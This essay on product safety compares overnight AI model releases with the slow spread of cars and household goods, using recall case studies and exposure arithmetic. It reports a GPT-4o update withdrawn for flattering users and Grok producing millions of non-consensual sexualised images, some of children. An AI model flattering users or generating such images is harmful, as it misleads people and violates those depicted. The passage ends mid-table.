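# Overnight Release of AI Models and the Gradual Spread of Ordinary Products

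## How cars and AI models reach their users

In an overnight release, a company replaces one AI model with another for most or all of a service's users within a few days. Chatbot companies do this several times a year. Few other products change so quickly for so many people. A new car or washing machine reaches its buyers over months and years, and in that time the early owners use it, overload it, complain about it and occasionally get hurt. This produces field data, which is evidence from real use after sale or release, such as complaints, warranty claims, injuries and (for software) usage logs. Field data can reveal a fault that the maker's tests missed, and a recall can follow while most of the eventual buyers still don't own the product.

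Durable products such as cars spread gradually because factories make a limited number each month, prices start high, and households keep the old one until it breaks. Nobody planned this as a safety measure, but it provides some protection. None of these limits apply to an AI model. The factors that determine how much protection is lost include how slowly cars spread and how fast models do.

### The adoption curve

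Market penetration is the share of a product's eventual users that it has reached at a given time. On a graph against time it usually makes a stretched S. Few people buy at first, because the thing is expensive or unfamiliar or comes only on luxury versions. Then it becomes ordinary and the line climbs steeply. Near the top it flattens again, since the people still without it are mostly the ones who can't afford it or don't want it. The simplest formula for such a curve is the logistic, in which penetration p (a number between 0 and 1) grows at the rate

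dp/dt = k · p · (1 − p)

where k sets the overall speed. Growth is slow when hardly anyone has the product, fastest at the halfway point, and slow again when hardly anyone lacks it.

Side airbags, for example, took 10 years to become available in a quarter of US vehicles and only five more to reach half. Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine, reported these estimates from the Highway Loss Data Institute, an American nonprofit that studies insurance claims. The Institute expected side airbags to reach 95% after 31 years, 16 years after they reached half. On a logistic curve through the first two points, going from half to 95% would take about 13 years. The final stage tends to take longer than it would on such a curve because some people never give up an old car.

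Household technologies have also spread gradually. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* uses historical data to show that electricity took about four decades to go from zero to 70% of American households, and the telephone took about six. Adoption has sped up since. Epoch AI's fitted trend for the time to reach 70% falls from around 40 years in 1900 to around 17 in 2000, which is still a long time for hazards to become apparent.

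### How long the car fleet takes to turn over

New cars spread slowly because so many older ones are already in use. According to S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025), Americans registered just over 16 million new light vehicles in 2024, about one for every 18 of the 289 million in use, and scrapped about 4.5% of the fleet. At that rate of registration, replacing the whole fleet would take 18 years if the oldest vehicles were always scrapped first.

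New cars are not replacing old ones any faster. *U.S. VEHICLE SALES UNLIKELY TO REGAIN PRE-PANDEMIC LEVELS THIS DECADE* (Mobility Global, 2026) forecasts 16.1 million U.S. sales in 2026. The average American car is now 13 years old, as Kirchner (2026) reported in December in *Why Toyota Sees America's New Car Crisis As An Opportunity*. *What's really driving the aftermarket in 2026?* (S&P Global Mobility, 2026) estimates that the average age of Europe's cars will pass 14 years in 2026. It also counts 1.6 billion light vehicles worldwide.

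*Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (Highway Loss Data Institute, 2024) has the best figures on how a single feature spreads. The institute matched US registration counts with records of which makes and model years had each feature, then fitted a curve to the past data and extended it into future years.

| Feature | First model year | Share of US vehicles, 2023 | Predicted year of 95% | Years from introduction |
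|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic stability control | 1995 | 80% | 2034 | 39 |
| Rear camera | 2002 | 57% | 2040 | 38 |
| Front automatic emergency braking | 2006 | 28% | 2045 | 39 |
| Blind spot monitoring | 2007 | 30% | 2045 | 38 |
| Adaptive cruise control with lane centering | 2014 | 5% | after 2050 | more than 36 |

(The 80% for stability control includes vehicles on which it was only an option. The other rows estimate how many vehicles really have the feature.)

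US law has required rear cameras on nearly all new passenger vehicles since May 2018, but five years later little more than half the cars on the road had them. They are forecast to reach 95% of cars 22 years after the requirement. For stability control, compulsory since September 2011, the forecast is 23 years. So even when every new car has a feature, the fleet needs about two decades to catch up, and before that the feature takes years to spread from luxury models to cheaper ones. The last few percentage points are the least certain part of the forecast, since the fitted curve assumes that every vehicle will eventually have the feature, and collectors may keep older cars that lack it. The nearer predictions seem fairly stable. The National Safety Council, citing the Institute's 2025 update, reports that 55% of vehicles are predicted to have front automatic braking by 2029, in line with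 the 51% that the 2024 edition predicted for 2028.

These figures are for features across all makers. A defect is usually in one car model or one supplier's part, and it eventually reaches everyone who buys that model over its production run. That takes a few years rather than forty, but it is still gradual, and early buyers are exposed first.

### What an AI model is and where it runs

The AI model behind a chatbot is a very large file of numbers. A company trains the model by adjusting those numbers repeatedly, first until it predicts text well and then until it behaves as the company wants. The company then loads copies of the file onto specialised chips in data centres. When somebody types a question, the app sends the text over the internet to a data centre, where a machine uses the numbers to compute a reply and sends it back. Engineers call this computation inference. The user's phone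 or laptop does almost none of the computing and, for the large services, holds no copy of the model.

The machine running a model can be in a different country from the user. When OpenAI released the model GPT-6.1 Terra in October 2026, it could not offer customers inference inside the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* explained that the limit applied to where the computation happens, not where the user is.

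This is why a model can change overnight. The company sends incoming questions to machines that hold the new file, and everyone whose questions go there gets the new model. Ordinary software spreads more slowly because each device has to download and install its own copy, and owners put it off. Apple's iOS 18 took around five weeks to reach half of eligible iPhones and around five months to reach 70%, according to Epoch AI. That is faster than a new car feature spreads, but most people were still using the old version for several weeks.

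### New users, new models and other companies' products

AI can spread in different ways and at very different speeds. An app can gain users, a new model can replace the old one inside an app that people already use, or a model can reach people through another company's product, perhaps without their knowing. People who say that AI is "spreading fast" often don't specify which they mean.

The growth of AI apps makes headlines and is remarkably fast, but it still follows an adoption curve. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within about two months of its launch in late 2022. Epoch AI estimated that about 10% of Americans used it weekly after just under two years, and about 30% some six months later. It passed a billion weekly users in under four years, compared with eight and a half for Facebook, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. On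 November 2, 2026, an OpenAI executive put the figure at 1.2 billion, with 200 million added in two months, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). People heard about the app, tried it and came back, and early users met its faults before later ones arrived. The argument that AI spreads slowly through the economy is also about this kind of adoption.

When a company replaces the model inside an app, existing users don't have to buy, download or choose anything. On October 7, 2026, OpenAI began moving ChatGPT's main chat to GPT-6 worldwide for subscribers to the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans. It said the Free plan and the cheaper Go plan would follow "starting tomorrow". Enterprise customers' administrators could hold the change back, but people on the Free plan had no such option. ChatGPT had between 1 and 1.2 billion weekly users at the time. OpenAI gave no end date for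 the rollout, so the most one can say is that every large group of users had begun to switch within two days.

Free ChatGPT users got three new default models in about five months. On May 5, OpenAI began giving all ChatGPT users GPT-5.5 Instant and let paying customers keep the previous model for three months, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). On August 6, OpenAI announced in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Luna would become the default for Free and Go users "this week". The Next Web's *OpenAI removes the daily limit on free ChatGPT chats* noted that Luna replaced GPT-5.5 Instant. GPT-6 followed in October. On November 23, MacRumors (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Sol was rolling out to subscribers in the same chat tab.

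Models change more often than the named releases suggest. OpenAI revised GPT-5.5 Instant on May 28, about three weeks after launching it, without changing its name. The model can also change partway through a conversation. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 in March 2026, existing chats automatically continued on its successors, according to the company's *Model Release Notes*.

Where users can choose between models, the choice is mostly limited to those who pay. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, citing Bloomberg, put paying users at over 100 million of ChatGPT's more than 1.2 billion weekly users. The rest, roughly eleven in twelve, get whatever model OpenAI currently serves on the free plan.

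AI models also reach users through other companies' products. An AI company rents out its models through an application programming interface, or API, which lets another firm's software send text to the model and receive the reply. A homework app or a bank's help desk may work like this, and the bank's customers have probably never thought about the model. The firm that builds the product decides when to switch models, and it can wait. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, for example, it left its API unchanged. Even so, developers often switch quickly. Epoch AI looked at OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many companies' models, and found that nearly all paid use of Anthropic's models moved to the newest one within two months. Google's customers were slower, and Gemini 2.0 Flash remained the most used Gemini model after several newer versions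 had appeared.

A developer can also switch models without deciding to. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 Instant in its API under the name "chat-latest", according to The AI Track's *OpenAI Makes GPT-5.5 Instant the Default ChatGPT Model*. A product that uses this name instead of a fixed version switches when OpenAI assigns the name to a new model. The switch in those products is much closer to overnight than the two-month average suggests.

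### Exposure, and the buffer around it

Exposure, unlike penetration alone, measures how much chance a fault has had to do harm. It is the number of people who use a product or are affected by it, multiplied by how long or how often. For a car, that includes passengers and pedestrians as well as the driver.

Gradual sales hold exposure down more than they hold down penetration. Suppose a maker sells 200,000 cars of one model a year, evenly, for five years. At the end of the first year it has reached 20% of its eventual buyers. But those cars have been on the road for half a year on average, so they have run up only 100,000 car-years. By the end of the fifth year the million cars have run up 2.5 million. The first year holds 4% of the five years' exposure. (In general, with steady sales of s cars a year, exposure after t years is s·t²/2, so it starts very small and grows with the square of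 time.)

When a chatbot with a billion weekly users switches everyone to a new model at once, the model accumulates a billion user-weeks of use, or about 19 million user-years, in the first week and the same again in the second. Exposure to the new model therefore starts close to its full rate, while exposure to the car builds from almost nothing. This comparison covers only how exposure grows over time, since a week of chatting and a week of driving are not equally dangerous, and some weekly users ask only one question about a recipe.

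The exposure buffer is the period when a product is in real use but has reached only some of its eventual users. It lasts five years for the car in the example and some months for iOS 18. For GPT-6 on the free plan, it lasted the one day that paying customers had the model first, plus the time OpenAI's servers took to switch over.

A company can deliberately create a buffer through a staged rollout, in which it releases a product to a growing share of users and decides at each step whether to continue, pause or withdraw. The decisions matter as much as the growing share, because a company may spread a launch over several days only to keep its servers from overloading. OpenAI often describes a feature as "rolling out gradually", and wrote in August 2025 that GPT-5 was "slowly rolling out" to everyone. In the October release, OpenAI announced when free users would get the new model before subscribers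 had used it for a day. It could still have paused, but the date didn't depend on anything learned from the subscribers' use.

A model's operator can also roll back a release by replacing the new model or update with the earlier version, which a carmaker with a bad part cannot do. A rollback uses the same machinery as the release and can be just as quick. OpenAI updated GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, when ChatGPT had about 500 million users, and had reverted the update by April 29 because the model had become too eager to agree with people. That June, it withdrew a new version of a smaller model, o4-mini, in under a week, after automated monitoring detected a rise in flagged content.

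An error in a model can't be fixed until somebody notices it. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI reduced the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on its answers at two settings, and by mistake also reduced it at a third, the one for users who wanted extended reasoning. OpenAI restored the third setting 25 days later, on February 4.

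## How field data has revealed hazards in cars and household goods

Slow sales protect later buyers only if somebody notices harm to early buyers and acts on it. In the United States, that job falls mainly to two federal agencies. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) covers vehicles, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) covers more than 15,000 other types of product, according to its *NEISS Overview Fact Sheet* (2026). Neither agency normally checks a new product before it goes on sale, so hazards that the maker missed or ignored usually emerge when people use the product.

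Both agencies have dealt with many faults this way, but they have also missed hazards for years while the evidence was in their own files.

### How a car defect becomes a recall

NHTSA relies most on complaints from owners, who can write, phone or fill in a form on its website. *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts To Identify and Investigate Vehicle* (2015), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, found that one employee did the first reading of all the complaints received in 2014, nearly 78,000 in total or about 330 each working day. He spent roughly half of his time on other duties, which left well under a minute per complaint. He passed about 10% of them to eight screeners who were more specialised. He estimated that 50 to 75% of complaints named the wrong part of the car, and that about a quarter didn't say enough to show whether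 there was a safety problem.

Carmakers often learn of a bad part early from their own accounts, because dealers bill them for repairs under warranty. The TREAD Act of 2000, which Congress passed after Firestone tyres failed on Ford Explorers, gave NHTSA the power to demand this kind of information. Makers now send the agency "early warning" reports, mostly every quarter, according to NHTSA's *Early Warning Reporting*. Some of the data are only counts of warranty claims, complaints and property damage claims for each model. Makers must also report every claim or notice of a death or injury, and send copies of field reports, in which their own engineers and others outside the dealerships describe particular failures.

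NHTSA's investigators told the DOT Office of Inspector General that the counts in makers' early warning data were of little use. A car may have over 15,000 components, but makers had to sort their problems into 24 categories. A faulty airbag part inside a seat could reasonably go under airbags, seats or the electrical system. Some makers wrote "strange odor" in their field reports to avoid the word "fire". NHTSA had never used its power to inspect makers' records, and one maker of recreational vehicles sent no early warning data for about ten years. The agency's statistical tests also lacked a baseline for the counts expected without a defect, so staff couldn't tell a real trend from chance.

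When screeners do see a pattern, they propose an investigation. In 2013 NHTSA declined 32 of 56 such proposals for light vehicles and recorded no reason for 18 of the refusals. An investigation starts with a preliminary evaluation, which the agency aims to finish in 120 days. A longer engineering analysis may follow, with a goal of 365 days. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process for Safety* (2023) found that 26 of 27 investigations sampled from 2018 and 2019 had missed their targets. Preliminary evaluations had been open for 617 days on average and engineering analyses for 1,001. At that pace, the two stages together would take more than four years, most of a typical car model's production run. Preliminary evaluations in a small sample from 2021 averaged 296 days, still more than double the target.

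Most recalls happen without a formal investigation. In 2019 NHTSA oversaw 966 recalls covering 38.6 million vehicles and opened only 88 investigations. Makers often recalled vehicles before the agency opened a case, and often after informal discussions with its staff. The slow official procedure therefore matters most when a maker doesn't know about a defect or doesn't want to admit it.

### Household goods

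The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) also collects evidence through the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS). Staff review records from a sample of hospital emergency departments and note which product each injury involved, and the Commission uses the counts to estimate national totals. CPSC's *NEISS Frequently Asked Questions* warns that the injuries are "associated with" a product, which didn't necessarily cause them. For example, a fall from a ladder counts as a ladder injury even if the ladder had no defect.

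NEISS tracks common injuries well but is poor at detecting rare ones. It draws on roughly 70 of more than 5,000 emergency departments and has no hospitals in 14 states, as CPSC (2026) acknowledged in July when it announced a replacement. If a new fault sent 100 people to emergency departments spread evenly around the country, the sampled hospitals would see one or two of them. The replacement would collect data electronically from hospitals in all 50 states by early 2027. But Foley & Lardner's *CPSC Announces Updated National Electronic Injury Surveillance System* (2026) reports that four Democratic lawmakers have asked the Commission to pause it, citing concerns including patient privacy and the use of AI.

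The law also requires a company to tell the Commission when it has information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or poses an unreasonable risk of injury or death. The Commission's rules give the company 24 hours to report. The weakness of this requirement is that the company is the first to judge whether the information about its own product "reasonably supports" that conclusion.

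Even when it has the reports, the Commission can do less than NHTSA. Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act generally stops it from naming a product in a warning until the maker has had a chance to comment, and the maker can sue to block publication. To force a recall, the Commission has to win an administrative case, whose outcome the company can appeal, or go to federal court over an imminent hazard, so in practice it negotiates.

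### How many recalled products get repaired

A recall offers owners a repair, a replacement or a refund, but many never take it up. The best-documented example is the recall of airbags from the Japanese supplier Takata, whose inflators can explode and throw metal into the car. By January 2021, twelve years after the first recall, carmakers had repaired or otherwise accounted for about 50 million of 67 million inflators in the United States, or 75%, according to NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2021). Only one of the 19 makers had passed 90%. Repairs also slowed, from 7.5 million inflators in 2019, according to NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2020), to fewer than 5 million in 2020.

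This repair was free, fixed a part that can kill, and received enormous publicity, so ordinary recalls may well do worse. Older cars change hands, and the new owners may never get the recall letter. In December 2026 the trustee of a Takata compensation fund urged states to require recall repairs when owners renew a registration or sell a car, according to EconoTimes' *Takata Fund Trustee Urges States To Require Recall Completion* (2026). The official figures also deserve some caution, because another audit found that NHTSA had the authority to verify makers' completion rates and didn't do so, according to a summary in Safe Home Alabama's *OIG Report on NHTSA Light Passenger Vehicle Recalls*.

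### Four recalls compared

The correction lag is the time between when enough harm has occurred to reveal a hazard and when the hazard is removed. The starting point is hard to date exactly, so the table gives the time from the first clear signal to the first recall.

| Product | Number in use or sold | Known harm | First clear signal | Recall | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung Galaxy Note 7 | 2.5 million worldwide at first recall | 26 US burn reports by mid-September 2016 | August 2016 | September 2016 | Under two weeks |
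| GM ignition switch | About 2.6 million cars | 124 deaths, 275 injuries | September 2003 | February 2014 | Over 10 years |
| Takata airbags | About 67 million US inflators | At least 28 US deaths, over 400 injuries | 2004 | First in 2008, nationwide in 2015 | 4 and 11 years |
| Fisher-Price Rock 'n Play | 4.7 million | More than 50 deaths | December 2012 | April 2019 | Over 6 years |

### The Galaxy Note 7

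Samsung put the Galaxy Note 7 phone on sale on August 19, 2016. Within a week owners were posting pictures of burnt phones, and on September 2 Samsung stopped sales and offered to replace all 2.5 million. The formal US recall came on September 15. By then Samsung had received 92 US reports of overheating batteries, out of about a million phones, or roughly one in 11,000.

Samsung's phone spread much faster than any car, and its fault was discovered much faster too. When a phone catches fire on a bedside table, the owner knows which product is at fault and can post a photograph the same day. Fast sales also helped reveal the fault, since a launch of 10,000 phones a month might have produced only one fire, and Samsung might not have known whether it was a fluke.

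Samsung responded quickly, but its first fix failed. The replacement phones had batteries from a different supplier, and some caught fire too, because those batteries had a different defect. Samsung ended production on October 11. It and the phone networks then sent out software updates that limited charging, and by January 2017 owners had returned about 96% of the phones, a far higher response than the Takata recall ever got.

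### The GM ignition switch

The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt, the Saturn Ion and several related General Motors cars turned too easily. A driver's knee or a heavy key ring could knock it from "run" to "accessory" while the car was moving, which shut off the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and airbags.

NHTSA received early complaints about the ignition switch. In September 2003 an Ion driver reported that the engine had cut out three times when a knee touched the keys, and a contractor filed the complaint under headlight switches. In June 2005 a Cobalt owner sent the agency a copy of a letter to GM that identified the ignition switch as the cause and said, "This is a safety/recall issue if there ever was one." GM also filed its own reports of the fault under different categories, putting one employee's account under engine cooling, another's under electrical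 problems, and a service bulletin under steering.

In February 2007, a Wisconsin state trooper investigating a fatal Cobalt crash saw that the ignition switch had been in the accessory position. The trooper found five complaints on NHTSA's website about Cobalts shutting off on the road, and concluded that the switch had apparently kept the airbags from inflating. GM passed the trooper's report to NHTSA, where two employees read it, but neither noted the link between the switch and the airbags.

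That November a NHTSA panel considered investigating why airbags in these cars weren't inflating, and declined. The DOT Office of Inspector General found that the panel had misunderstood how the airbags worked. An agency investigator had also argued that the Cobalt and Ion drew such complaints at about the same rate as similar cars. But airbags fail to inflate in many crashes for good reasons, so an average rate could hide a defect that was killing people. The screener assigned to keep watching the problem left in 2008, and nobody took over. In 2010 another screener looked again, saw that the complaint rate was falling, and dropped the matter. GM had by then fitted a stronger switch to newer cars without changing the part number, which may help explain the fall. From 2012 GM sent some of its reports in a newer Microsoft Word format that NHTSA's software couldn't read, which staff noticed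 only after the recall.

By the time GM told NHTSA of the recall on February 7, 2014, the agency had received 9,266 complaints about the affected cars. Most were probably about other problems, which helped hide the pattern. Nobody linked the relevant reports for the first four years, and when a state trooper did, NHTSA didn't act. GM also failed to report the defect, and in 2015 it agreed to pay $900 million to settle a federal criminal case for concealing it.

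GM first said it knew of 13 deaths linked to its ignition switches. Kenneth Feinberg, the lawyer it hired to compensate victims, eventually linked 124 deaths to them, Fortune (2015) reported. These deaths were hard to identify because a car that runs off the road and hits a tree after a switch failure looks like any other crash, and people check the switch's position only if they already suspect it.

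### Takata airbags

An airbag inflator burns a chemical propellant to produce gas. In Takata's inflators, heat and moisture degraded the propellant over several years until it burned too violently and burst the inflator's metal case. Neither road tests of new cars nor the first few years of ordinary driving would have shown this.

The first known rupture of a Takata airbag inflator in a car in the United States was in 2004, in a Honda Accord in Alabama. Honda and Takata treated it as an anomaly. Honda recalled about 4,000 cars in November 2008 and added more over the following years, each time on the theory that only particular batches were bad. NHTSA opened an inquiry in 2009 and closed it after six months. In 2017 Takata pleaded guilty to fraud for giving carmakers false test data. Honda, its biggest customer, had left about 1,700 death and injury claims out of its early warning reports,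 though most of those had nothing to do with inflators.

The first failure was a lack of honest reporting, which made every later step harder. By 2014 NHTSA knew a good deal about the problem, but the recalls were still too narrow because carmakers had limited many of them to humid regions. That August an airbag inflator exploded in a 2007 Ford Mustang in North Carolina, outside the recall area, and Automotive Fleet reported that this rupture largely prompted NHTSA to push for a wider recall. In May 2016, after confirming the cause, NHTSA announced that the recalls would add 35 to 40 million inflators to the 28.8 million already covered.

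The latest Takata recall went much better because it came before any ruptures. In November 2026 Honda and Toyota recalled about 1.6 million cars whose inflators contain a drying agent, a type that earlier recalls had not covered. According to Claims Journal's *Honda, Toyota Recalling 1.6 Million Vehicles Over Takata Airbag Rupture Risk* (2026), testers had analysed inflators and simulated how they would degrade, and the carmakers acted on early signs of damage. Some of the cars are more than 20 years old, so this kind of monitoring has to continue for decades.

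It isn't routine yet, even for airbags. *Eleventh US motorist death tied to banned Chinese air bag component* (Shepardson, 2026) described a separate set of Chinese-made replacement inflators that have killed people in otherwise survivable crashes. The reported incidents go back to May 2023, and NHTSA banned the part in April 2026, after fatal ruptures in ten crashes. An eleventh person died in Dallas in August. The ban stopped new sales but couldn't remove inflators already installed in cars.

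### The Fisher-Price Rock 'n Play

The Rock 'n Play was a baby bed that held an infant at a 30-degree slope. Fisher-Price launched it in October 2009 and marketed it for overnight sleep, although pediatricians advised that babies should sleep flat on their backs. The company had tested it on 62 infants and consulted one doctor, who was not a pediatrician, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Infant Deaths in Inclined Sleepers* (2021).

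The warnings began within a year of the product's release. Australia's consumer regulator objected in June 2010, and in 2011 a British midwives' organisation said that it must not be used as a cot. In October 2012 a mother reported that her son had stopped breathing in the product. In December Fisher-Price received its first report of a death, of a 15-week-old whose autopsy had found no specific cause. The company closed both cases when it heard nothing further from the families. In 2013 a pediatrician wrote to say the product was unsafe, and the company replied by suggesting that worried parents consult their pediatricians.

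People at Fisher-Price read the reports of deaths in the Rock 'n Play but treated each death as a separate misfortune, and a baby who dies in bed may have died of a cause unrelated to the product. By February 2018 the company knew of 14 deaths and told the Commission that the information didn't reasonably support the conclusion that the product was defective. It hired the consulting firm Exponent, which calculated that the risk of death was lower in a Rock 'n Play than in a crib or bassinet.

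The Commission's staff rejected that comparison. Exponent had estimated the number of cribs in use from sales, but families hand cribs down and sell them second-hand, so it probably counted far too few babies sleeping in cribs. This made cribs look more dangerous than they were. The problem is a general one with field data, because a maker may know roughly how many people have been hurt but have a poor idea of how many use the product.

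The Commission, which had also known of injuries and deaths since 2012, first raised its concerns with the company in February 2018. It then commissioned a $248,000 study of how babies move on a slope. In May 2018 it warned parents about inclined sleepers in general but, because of section 6(b), did not name the Rock 'n Play. Early in 2019 it accidentally sent the magazine Consumer Reports data that still included product names. The magazine counted at least 29 deaths and asked for comment on April 1. The recall came on April 12, and the House Oversight Committee found that neither the company nor the Commission had been planning one before the magazine got in touch.

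In a survey published a year later, one in ten childcare centres looking after babies said they still used inclined sleepers. The Commission banned such products in a rule of June 2, 2021. The House Oversight Committee (2022) noted that the rule came after the committee had announced a hearing on the subject.

### How much the gradual sales helped

These cases can't show how often gradual spread protects people, because the three slow ones are famous for having gone wrong. Many of the 966 vehicle and equipment recalls in 2019 were probably successes, now forgotten outside the industry, in which the maker found a bad part early. Most eventual buyers in those cases never had the part, but recall statistics don't count them.

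The benefit does depend on timing in a simple way. Suppose a maker sells a product evenly over T years, the first clear signal comes after a years, and the correction takes another L years. The share of buyers who never get the faulty version is then

1 − (a + L)/T

or zero if the correction comes after sales have ended. The Rock 'n Play was on sale for nine and a half years, and the first death report came after a little over three. If Fisher-Price had withdrawn it a year later, more than half of those who eventually bought one would have been spared. The real share would have been larger, since sales were growing. Annual revenue from the product rose from about $10 million in 2011 to $35 million in 2017. Gradual sales gave Fisher-Price plenty of time, and it spent that time selling.

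GM and Takata also had years to protect later buyers, and mostly wasted them. In all three cases, more data would have helped less than one might expect. NHTSA had thousands of complaints about the GM cars and several statistical tests, but a trooper with one wrecked car and five complaints found the defect. Too few people understood the product, looked closely at individual cases, and could make somebody act.

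Regulators could also protect consumers without waiting for field data. Canada's health agency decided that the Rock 'n Play didn't meet the rules for bassinets and told Fisher-Price that it couldn't market the product there for sleep. The company stopped selling it in Canada in July 2011, two months before the first of the deaths that it later reported to the American regulator.

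## What slow spread protects against, and what an overnight release loses

Slow spread works as a safeguard only if several things are true together:

1. Testing before release misses some hazards.
2. Real use reveals them.
3. People need time to recognise a hazard, and the maker needs time to remove it.
4. A product that spreads slowly has few users in the meantime.
5. An AI model released overnight has nearly all of its users in the meantime.

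If all of these hold, an overnight release harms people whom a slower release would have spared. The evidence is stronger for some of them than for others. The number of people spared depends mostly on how long the correction takes.

### Testing, use and the time in between

Tests miss things, as the Rock 'n Play and Takata recalls showed. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give AI examples in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The hospital software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly "predicting" an illness that doctors were already treating. The developers of the early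 Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, evidently didn't expect conversations to last more than a handful of turns, and it behaved bizarrely in long ones.

Testers could have found both faults without a mass release. One told to keep chatting all afternoon would probably have run into Sydney's. Only some of the problems that tests miss require widespread use to find, mainly harms too rare to appear in any test group and user behavior that nobody at the company imagined.

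People discover a hazard through use only if somebody connects the harm to the product. That took days for the Galaxy Note 7 and years for the GM ignition switch. An AI company has better information than a carmaker at the start, because every conversation passes through its servers and can be logged, while GM had no way to see a driver's knee touch a key ring. But the log covers only the conversation. If someone asks a chatbot about a medicine and then takes the wrong dose, the company may have a record of the exchange but not of the hospital visit.

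As for the time in between, slow sales help only if the correction is quicker than the spread, which at GM it wasn't.

### The number of people harmed before the fix

If the number of people using a product stays constant, simple arithmetic gives the harm that a hazard does before somebody removes it:

people harmed = K + h × E × L

The product harms K people before anyone recognises the hazard. K depends, among other things, on how often the same harm happens without the product. The product then harms h × E people a day for L days, until the fix arrives. The harm rate h is the chance that the product harms a given user on a given day, E is the number of people exposed, and L is the correction lag.

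Suppose a fault has a 1 in 10 million chance of harming each user per day, that it takes 20 cases to recognize the fault, and that correcting it takes another 30 days. A chatbot company could release a model with this fault to a billion people at once, or to 1% of them first. A carmaker whose cars have an equally dangerous fault sells 1,000 cars a day, each with one user.

| Release | People exposed | Time until the 20th case | Harmed during the 30-day lag | Total harmed |
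|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at once | 1 billion | about 5 hours | 3,000 | 3,020 |
| 1% of users first | 10 million | 20 days | 30 | 50 |
| Car, 1,000 sold a day | about 632,000 at the 20th case | about 632 days | about 2 | about 22 |

The car needs an integral because its exposure keeps growing. After t days there are 1,000t cars on the road, which harm 1,000ht people a day, so the total up to that point is

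∫₀ᵗ 1,000hs ds = 500ht² = t²/20,000

This reaches 20 when t is about 632. Thirty days later it is still only about 22.

The first 20 people get hurt in all three cases, and spreading the product slowly only makes their injuries take longer to add up. Nearly all the benefit of partial exposure comes between the time people know, or could know, about the hazard and the time the maker removes it.

A stage therefore has to be long enough to reveal the hazard. The 1% stage above needs 20 days for that and another 30 for the correction. If the company gets impatient and releases the model to everyone after a week, the model will have harmed only about seven people by then, too few for anyone to recognise the hazard. The other 13 cases needed to recognise it then arrive in about three hours, and the total again comes to 3,020, so the week of caution has prevented no harm. The full 50 days would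 have taken up most of the nine weeks between the releases of GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 to free ChatGPT users.

Underreporting also delays detection. If only one in ten cases is reported to someone keeping count, the hazard has to harm about 200 people before it can be detected, and the 1% stage has to last 230 days.

The car's total is so low partly because the example gives its maker a lag of only 30 days. If the lag is a year and sales continue at the same pace, the total rises to about 50. With ten years, roughly GM's record, it rises to more than 900. Slow sales limit the harm from a maker's delay, up to a point. An overnight release offers no such protection, because every extra day of delay adds another 100 people to the total.

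### When a quick withdrawal is enough

An AI company, however, can restore the old model in hours without sending its users a recall letter, while the Takata repairs took more than a decade. If the lag L is short, the overnight release looks much better. With a lag of one day, it harms 120 people in the example. With a lag of about seven hours, it harms 50, the same as the 1% stage, and the episode ends in half a day instead of seven weeks.

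So a fast enough rollback can replace the exposure buffer completely. But switching the servers is usually the shortest part of L. Before that, somebody has to notice the cases, work out that the model is responsible, and persuade whoever is in charge to act. OpenAI took four days to withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update and 25 days to restore the thinking time it had mistakenly cut from GPT-5.2. Neither fault was like the one in the example, but at 100 people a day, those delays would mean 400 and 2,500 people harmed after the first 20.

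The company also needs a safe version to go back to. If the earlier version has the same fault, or the hazard comes from a feature the company wants to keep, it may have to release a series of patches instead of rolling back. And if the company has let people download the model, it can't delete their copies.

Even a perfect rollback only prevents new cases of harm. It doesn't restore files that an AI agent has deleted, return money sent to a fraudster, or remove insecure code that a model wrote and a programmer has since built into another product. It also doesn't delete a picture that thousands of people have saved, and the harm from that picture can keep growing after the withdrawal because people can share it without the model.

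### Grok's image editing

In December 2025 and January 2026, the chatbot Grok produced millions of sexualised images within days. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes Grok and is a sister company of the social network X. Users of X can tag @Grok under a post, and it replies publicly there. From about April 2025 its replies could include edited photographs, and by May some users were asking for pictures of women with their clothes removed.

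The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) describes what followed in detail. On December 23 and 24, xAI rolled out an "Edit Image" button for pictures on X, including other people's. On December 28, the two companies learned that people were using Grok to make sexual images without consent, and X started its crisis protocol. On December 31, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok made about 312,000 images in the nine days before his post and over 4.4 million in the nine days that began with it.

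Conger and her colleagues used two AI models to sort 525,000 of these images, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, classified a random sample of 20,000 images and estimated that 65% were sexualised, or about 3 million images between December 29 and January 8. Its figure is higher partly because it includes men and children. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which the Center estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because that count is small, the true total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone. Neither estimate accounts for whether the people pictured had consented, so the number of victims is unknown.

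The restrictions came in steps:

| Date in 2026 | Restriction |
|---|---|
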